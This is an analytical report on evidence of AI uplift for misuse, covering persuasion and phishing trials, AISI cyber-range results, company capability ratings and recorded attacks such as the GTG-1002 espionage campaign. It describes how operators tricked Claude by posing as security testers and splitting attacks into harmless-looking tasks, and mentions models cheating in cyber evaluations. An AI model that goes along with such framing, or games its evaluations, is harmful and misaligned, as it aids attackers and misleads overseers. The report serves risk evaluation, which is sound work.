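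Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to carry on. This resembles the laboratory results and suggests that AI could increase the number of attempts as well as the chance of success.

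Half the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues measured what an ordinary user gets from a product with its safeguards on, whereas the laboratory trial used models with their safety filters removed.

### Phishing and persuasion

Trials of common harms usually compare AI with a skilled person, rather than giving AI to one group of attackers and withholding it from another. They therefore show whether AI can replace that person.

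*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports a 54% click rate for both AI and human experts, with about 25 people in each group. With groups that small, the true rates could differ by almost 30 points in either direction, so the trial doesn't show that the two are equal. The much larger gap between AI and ordinary spam is harder to attribute to chance.

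The comparison was also not quite equivalent, because the human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system researched each person and wrote to them individually. Human experts who researched every target might have done better, at a much higher cost. The volunteers had also signed up expecting marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click on any link. In a fourth group, which received AI emails that a person had checked or improved, 56% clicked, so human help added little.

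Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025, has had much larger trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

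| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

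AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it was only about as persuasive as the coached champion debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up, which would help someone committing fraud.

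In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was a little over three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

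These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026. Among those who replied about policy, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had practically disappeared. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. Fading matters much more for political influence, where a campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, than for fraud, where the victim has already paid by the time the effect fades.

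The setting also favored AI. Professional canvassers presumably do most of their work face to face, where they can use their voice and manner and where nobody can produce 300 words in a second. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas people can ignore an unexpected message.

### How close each trial comes to the harm

The volunteers stand in for attackers in the weapons and hacking trials and for victims in the phishing and persuasion trials. Realistic victims are much easier to recruit than realistic attackers, because scammers target ordinary people. The trials also differ in how close they get to the actual harm before they end.

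| Trial | What researchers measure | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Biology on paper | Accurate answers or plans | All the practical work |
| Biology in a laboratory | Completed tasks | Getting a dangerous agent and the means to produce it, then using it |
| Hacking exercises | Completed practice attacks | Getting into a real, defended target and profiting from it |
| Phishing | Clicks on a link | The victim gives up a password or money, and the thief keeps it |
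| Fundraising | Money given | The person asking would have to be a fraud |

The fundraising trial comes closest to testing the harm itself, since people gave away money after talking to a machine. It still differs from fraud because the charity was genuine, the money was a bonus from the researchers, and people may guard their savings more carefully than a spare pound. But an evaluator needs fewer assumptions to draw conclusions about scams from donations than to draw conclusions about epidemics from a dish of healthy cells.

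### How much a negative result can show

The laboratory trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

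Trials need more participants when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 640 people. For a rise from 30% to 60%, also a doubling, they would need about 80. The 153 volunteers in the laboratory trial each attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At that rate, 640 people would spend about 95,000 hours. The 2,888 people in the fundraising experiment spent roughly 480 hours talking, because a typical conversation lasted ten minutes.

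For this reason alone, evidence of uplift will tend to appear sooner and look stronger for common harms. An evaluator who ranked domains by how clearly trials showed an effect would favour persuasion over biology even if AI helped equally in both. The laboratory result is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Volunteers also differ from real attackers in ways that could make the results too high or too low. Someone paid by the hour may give up where a fanatic would persist. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for years, while the volunteers had eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home. A real group could also recruit someone with laboratory training, who might use a model far more effectively than a novice. On the other hand, half the volunteers were studying or had studied a biological science, and none had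 to hide from the police.

Finally, trials of difficult work go out of date. The laboratory volunteers started with the models available in June 2025, and the results came out the following February. The hacking trial included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, but Anthropic had already described the newer Mythos Preview when RAND published the results in May 2026. Persuasion researchers can keep up with new models more easily because a conversation takes minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4.

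Written tests are a risky substitute for new laboratory trials. The two biology studies of February 2026 gave novices many of the same models, but AI made them about four times as accurate on written tests and perhaps only 1.4 times as likely to complete a laboratory task.

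## Offensive cyber capability tests and the dispute over what they show

Evaluators can put a model on a simulated network and see whether it breaks in, whereas they can't let one build a weapon. A cyber test can therefore cover most of an attack without volunteers or a laboratory. But a test of a model working alone has no control group, so it doesn't measure counterfactual uplift.

Hacking is also the domain where net-new harm is hardest to separate from amplified harm. Breaking into computers is an old crime, and skilled attackers have always looked for flaws that nobody else knew about. Each such flaw is new, and so is the exploit (the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access), but the method of finding the flaw may be decades old. People can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it shows a new danger.

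### Why the risk looked low in 2024

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk, largely because attackers already had other tools. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and could download free kits for testing a network's security. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. Sellers on criminal markets advertised tools that supposedly automated the search, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models.

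Defenders could run the same searches. They have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that can be exploited, but defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix what they find. Language models had already helped one popular fuzzer cover more code.

The verdict depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Someone who accepted the verdict in 2024 still had a reason to test each new model, because testing was one way to find out whether the third assumption had failed.

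Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that a company hosting a model can't easily tell a criminal's search for flaws from a security engineer's. This weakens the leverage argument in cyber, since a safeguard strict enough to stop the criminal will often stop the engineer too.

### Which stages of an attack get cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a great deal of them. An expert may need months to find an unknown flaw, for example, and such demands have kept complex attacks mostly in the hands of well-funded groups.

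They compared their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods. Their basket contains typical attacks.

1. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, after studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They divided each attack into stages and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most, using incident records and experts' estimates.
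3. For each bottleneck, they proposed tests of how much time, skill and repeated effort a model could save.
4. They proposed combining the results into a score for how far the model lowers the cost of attacks.

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is spent on finding a flaw and $2,000 on writing deceptive emails. A model that writes the emails for free lowers the total by 2%, while a model that halves the cost of finding the flaw lowers it by 40%. An evaluator who tested only the emails could give a perfect score to a model that barely reduced the attack's cost.

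Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only 6% at exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, and did not yet enable breakthroughs.

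That result is now old, and the test allowed the model only 30 commands per challenge. The model often failed because of small errors in those commands or because it kept trying minor variations of a failed idea. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that raising the limit on computing effort changes both the measured ability and the apparent rate of progress.

A more lasting weakness of the basket is that it contains only attacks that people already carry out, so it doesn't cover a new kind until someone adds it. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating it. Their conclusion about speed and scale doesn't show that cyber harm is amplified rather than net-new, because the net-new clause includes scale.

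### Whole attacks on small networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. The model starts without a password and must work through the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

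In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

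| Range | Model | When AISI reported it | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
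| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six could be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of finishing an attempt, a little under half, then ten attempts each would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The results on the second range are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

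Long attacks can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps and one failure ends the attack. If it passes each step 96.3% of the time, it completes 30% of its attempts. Raising that per-step rate to 98.4%, an improvement of about two percentage points, doubles the completion rate to 60%. An evaluator who counts only completed attacks may miss years of steady improvement and then see a sudden jump.

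These results support the view that AI speeds up known work. AISI deliberately placed a route through the network, and it describes both ranges as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. A competent professional could presumably have finished both ranges, and the new element was that the model needed no human guidance.

### The evidence behind OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber, its second-highest rating, in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest.

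NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw supplied by the testers into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that Astra had learned some of the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release.

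A fall from 100% to 39% suggests that memory helped with the original benchmark, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket describes a task where Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different known flaw it remembered. Socket considers this impressive but weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. The difference should matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can invent an attack, but it wouldn't matter to a criminal whose target still had the old flaw.

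Memory doesn't explain all of Astra's results, because in the test with newer flaws it found and used two that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that both had strengthened defences, and turned them into working attacks.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluation company Irregular, shows that Astra improved most over OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on long attack scenarios. Astra averaged 59% on a set of ten, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of them at least once. The gap was smaller on short, separate tasks, where both models already did well. One would expect this from the calculation about 32 steps, since small gains in reliability matter most in long attacks.

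The Critical rating doesn't show whether Astra's techniques are new, because a model can receive it for finding ordinary kinds of flaws in ordinary ways, as long as it does so without human help across many hardened systems. OpenAI's definition therefore weighs autonomy about as heavily as novelty.

OpenAI's largest figures so far come from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. OpenAI also rated this model Critical, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber had been rated High. According to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI said the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity.

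The 360 exploits for known Linux flaws are mostly evidence of speed, because an expert could look up each flaw and start from there. The 588 are harder to classify. A good researcher might have found any one of them, but could hardly have found them all in a few months. The phrase "helped develop" could also cover a lot of human work. To measure the uplift, OpenAI would need to report how many exploits the same researchers could have produced in the same time without the model.

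The Mozilla figure is the easiest to trust, because an outside organisation judged the severity of the flaws. OpenAI produced the Linux figures itself and has a commercial reason to present a security product as powerful.

### Anthropic's position

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a formal capability threshold for CBRN weapons but not for cyber operations, which it listed as an ability to investigate. A model's hacking ability could therefore increase greatly without crossing a threshold that required particular safeguards, although Anthropic was free to add them.

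Anthropic found a large increase in offensive cyber capability in 2026. It reported that Mythos Preview had discovered many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws.

The net-new clause concerns what people could have done with the baseline tools, so the age of a bug doesn't settle whether a model's discovery of it meets the clause. Human reviewers missed the OpenBSD bug for 27 years, which suggests that the model did something people couldn't. But perhaps nobody had spent enough hours on that code, in which case the model only put in time that people could have put in themselves.

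### A network with no planted route

AISI's hardest range is a stronger test of whether models can do more than follow known routes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the range, a simulated company with stronger security controls whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

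The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received a goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the work "original and experimental security research" and said the range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

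GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be that of its fastest run.

The result has some serious limitations:

- AISI turned off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
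- AISI also turned off one of the standard Windows protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, although most organisations depend on them.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones.

The configuration error matters a lot because defenders often work hardest to keep attackers out. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's statement that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any login credentials. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

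Twelve successes in twelve runs are also limited evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but provide little evidence of how many other networks it could break into. Evaluators would have learned more from one run on each of twelve different networks.

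AISI calls its findings a floor because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each improve the models' results. In July, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations earlier in the year, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before they count a success.

### Faster experts or a new ability

The argument that all this is amplification starts with attackers' goals and methods of entry. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents in the year to August 2026 began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Attackers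 who can already get in with a stolen password don't need original security research. The NCSC also said that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses more quickly and cheaply, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

This argument is good evidence about most attacks but weaker for the worst ones. Familiar routes work because many organisations are badly protected. A bank or power company that has closed those routes has been safe from most criminals because breaking in took rare skill, so a model that supplies that skill matters most there. If AI had no effect on attacks against 99 easy targets but let criminals break into one well-protected target, the number of incidents would barely change, but the total harm might rise considerably.

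Those who see a new ability point out that the models now do the part of the work that few people can do. In Google DeepMind's account of costs, the bottleneck was finding an unknown flaw and turning it into an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly failed at this in 2025, but Astra did it without guidance in 2026. Being able to run a thousand copies of a model overnight has different effects from having to hire experts, even if each step of the work is the same.

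The sceptics' best point is that a test range differs from a defended company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The range has no security team, so the test is too easy to represent an attack on a large bank, but perhaps not one on a small manufacturer that has no such team either.

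Comparing skilled teams with and without a model would do more to settle the dispute than another test of models alone. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It could give Zero Energy to several teams, some with a model and some without, to find out whether the unaided teams succeed and how long they take. If the unaided teams broke in within a week, the model would mainly be saving time. If they all failed after a month, it would be much harder to describe the model's work as ordinary expert work done faster.

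### How the answer depends on the clause

Much of the disagreement arises because people use different criteria for net-new harm. OpenAI and Meta list scale, actor and cost in their net-new clauses, while sceptics often have in mind technique, which neither company lists. Whether the same results show net-new harm depends on which criterion is used.

| What would have to be new | The outcome to test | Verdict on present evidence | Main reason for doubt |
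|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | An attack by a method that experts did not have | Undecided | Nobody has compared the models' methods with those of skilled teams |
| Actor | Someone without hacking skills takes over a hardened network | Probably net new | The person would need a model without working safeguards, and a way in |
| Scale | A small group attacks hundreds of hardened networks at once | Probably net new | Real defenders would notice and respond |
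| Cost | A hardened network falls for less than $200 of computing | Net new on the range, uncertain elsewhere | The price leaves out entry, evasion and failed attempts |

Cost is the easiest to check. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 for 15.4 hours of work, so a human attacker working at the same speed would have to charge less than $11 an hour to match it. People with these skills earn far more. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded against real networks, each success would cost about $16,800 in computing. That is too much for someone stealing a few hundred dollars, but easily affordable for a gang that expects a large ransom. The estimate assumes that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones and have no other consequences, though in practice each failure may alert a defender.

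The low price makes it possible to attack many networks at once. One expert, taking 20 hours per network, would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to attack 100 networks like "The Last Ones", which is easier than Zero Energy. A hundred copies of GPT-6.2 Astra could attack 100 networks like Zero Energy at the same time for about $16,800. If those networks were no harder than Zero Energy, half the attacks would be over in about 15 hours. A large intelligence agency could perhaps assemble enough people to do the same, but five criminals could not.

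The evidence on actors is more mixed than the table suggests. In the RAND trial, AI rarely enabled volunteers to complete the harder attacks, but the volunteers used 2025 models with safeguards on and had to direct the work themselves. Someone using Astra the way AISI did only has to state a goal. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone without cyber skills therefore gains much less from the public model than the range results imply, unless they are good at getting around refusals or can find a comparable model that doesn't refuse.

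Whether models can supply new techniques matters most when the attacker is a state. An intelligence agency already has experts, money and time, so it may gain little from cheap, competent hacking except volume. It would gain a lot from methods its own experts lacked. AISI's account of the models' experiments is the best public sign that models could supply such methods, but original work on an unfamiliar network falls far short of a method that would surprise the best human hackers.

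An evaluator who uses the clause as OpenAI and Meta wrote it should probably count autonomous hacking as net new, because the clause requires only one of the respects it lists. An evaluator who requires a new technique should wait for a comparison with humans before deciding. Both would still have reason to test for autonomous hacking, since the volume of attacks alone could cause severe harm.

### What became of the 2024 verdict

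Kapoor and colleagues may still have been right in 2024, because they were judging open models and the strongest results of 2026 come from closed ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 results, on a closed model, also fit their view. But their third assumption, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, is now much more doubtful.

Tests of closed models also give some indication of what open models will later be able to do. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Progress was uneven, and a joint British and American assessment in July found that the open model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

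Haigh assumed that open models trail models like Astra by four to six months, and expected open models with similar abilities to appear during 2027. Astra was released on 3 September 2026, so a gap of that length would end between January and March 2027. Developers' refusals and access limits would then do little to stop a capable attacker, who could run an open model privately and remove its safeguards. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the low-risk verdict of February 2024.

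## What recorded misuse shows

Capability tests show what a model can do when a tester asks, but they don't show what attackers ask for. Evidence about attackers comes from several kinds of observer, who each see a different part of the problem.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' reports on banned users | How attackers use a model, step by step | Other companies' users, privately run models and often the final damage |
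| Investigations of break-ins | What attackers did to real victims | AI help that left no trace |
| Fraud complaints | Victims and losses | Unreported fraud, and AI that the victim never noticed |
| Criminal forums | What criminals buy, sell and complain about | Groups that keep their methods to themselves |
| Counts of abuse imagery | How much AI-made material analysts find | Private collections |
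| Police records of violent attacks | What the attacker asked a chatbot | What the attacker would have done without it |

Most recorded misuse involves familiar crimes that AI helped criminals commit faster or with fewer people. Attackers have also used AI to find a few software flaws that nobody had reported before.

### Familiar methods at a lower cost

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, attackers mostly got in through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The main change was in labour, with single operators handling dozens of victims at once and some break-ins taking two or three hours.

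That finding is stronger because Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had seen. If entirely new techniques were common among the users it caught, this selection should have included some.

"Entirely new" is a demanding standard, though, and two of the cases come fairly close to it. Both involved new flaws, although looking for flaws is an old method. In one case, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, had AI search security products for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. In the other case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented weakness in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and took over at least four sites.

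Google has a wider view than most AI companies, because it also investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first previously unknown software flaw that the group believed criminals had exploited with AI's help. The exploit got around the second step of a login but still required a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

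The same edition found that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do, and that AI had produced no breakthrough in propaganda campaigns. The emphasis has shifted between editions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. Three months later, the group again emphasised productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and writing malware.

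OpenAI's evidence also points mainly to amplified harm. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing work "rather than building new workflows around AI". OpenAI says it had by then disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, found that attackers typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

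These are mostly case studies, so they don't show how often attackers gain a new method. The nearest thing to a count is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched each user's actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

Of the 832 users, 69% used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, before an attack. Only 6.5% used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). They therefore used AI much more for preparation than for the later stages that the cyber ranges test.

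All 13,873 recorded actions matched techniques in the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that the misuse involved nothing new. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to known techniques, and the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack. A new way of combining old techniques would therefore be recorded as a list of old techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score measures how worrying a case is, so a user can score highly without having harmed anyone.

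### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

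The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and connected it to ordinary, mostly free hacking software. They told Claude they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and tricked Claude into taking part |
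| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed the services on them | Reviewed the findings |
| Break-in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and tested what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
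| Record-keeping | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It said people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Those figures leave out most of the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The operators also had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an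 important discovery.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the campaign's techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to check its account. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

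heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes two harsher reactions. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get more out of these models than anyone else. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks looked basic but that the way AI coordinated them was new.

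The critics are right about technique, and Anthropic largely agrees with them. Its report describes a framework that joined existing tools and contained little original exploit work. The remaining dispute is about labour. If Klein's estimate is right, AI replaced most of a ten-person team. That is a large saving, but probably not a new ability for a state that could have hired ten hackers. The harm would then be amplified for this attacker, unless the saving was large enough to count as net new by cost. Nobody has published the campaign's cost, and Klein's estimate is a judgment that wasn't tested against a human team.

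### The same approach with fewer resources

The case for calling a harm net-new is stronger when the attacker could not have hired a team to do the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware made with AI. Other people had written ransomware for years, but this person presumably could not have done so without AI.

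A year later, Anthropic found that the way GTG-1002 worked had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone could download similar frameworks. In the clearest example, a French-speaking activist, working alone and using stolen credentials to access AI, attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist then used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

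Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, the campaign was net new for the activist. But nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI, so the case has no baseline. A talented programmer might have managed much of it, given a year.

More autonomy also didn't reliably mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step. An evaluator who treated autonomy as a measure of harm would have underrated those attacks.

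### Fraud, forums and abuse imagery

One recorded fraud comes fairly close to Meta's scenario of a model that runs a romance scam by itself. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas that it passed off as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins to continue their conversations.

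Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At one message a minute, people would have needed about 39,000 hours to write them, which is two weeks' work for nearly 500 full-time workers. The company still used about one real person for every three AI personas, because the personas couldn't make video calls or follow users on social media. The fraud was familiar, and a large criminal organisation could have staffed it, but a small app company probably couldn't.

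Other scammers have made smaller changes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes groups that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. This should help scammers most where clumsy language would otherwise have made victims suspicious.

Complaints record how much people lose, but not how much of the loss AI caused, so estimates of AI's contribution vary widely. The earlier low and high estimates of what AI added to investment fraud, neither of them official, were about $0.3 billion and $1.5 billion. Those amounts equal about 4% and 20% of the losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI recorded in 2025.

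Criminals' discussions suggest slower adoption than the companies' cases do. When the security firm Sophos returned to several criminal forums in early 2025, it still found a good deal of scepticism about AI. But that was before the autonomous campaigns described above, and forum users who find a profitable method have little reason to explain it to competitors.

Criminals' spending may be better evidence of their demand for AI than their statements. Anthropic describes a market in stolen AI credentials, with brokers, resellers and fake discount services that steal their customers' logins. Some groups now break into companies only to get such credentials. The demand is evidently real, but not all of it comes from hackers. Resellers also serve people who want cheap access or live in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

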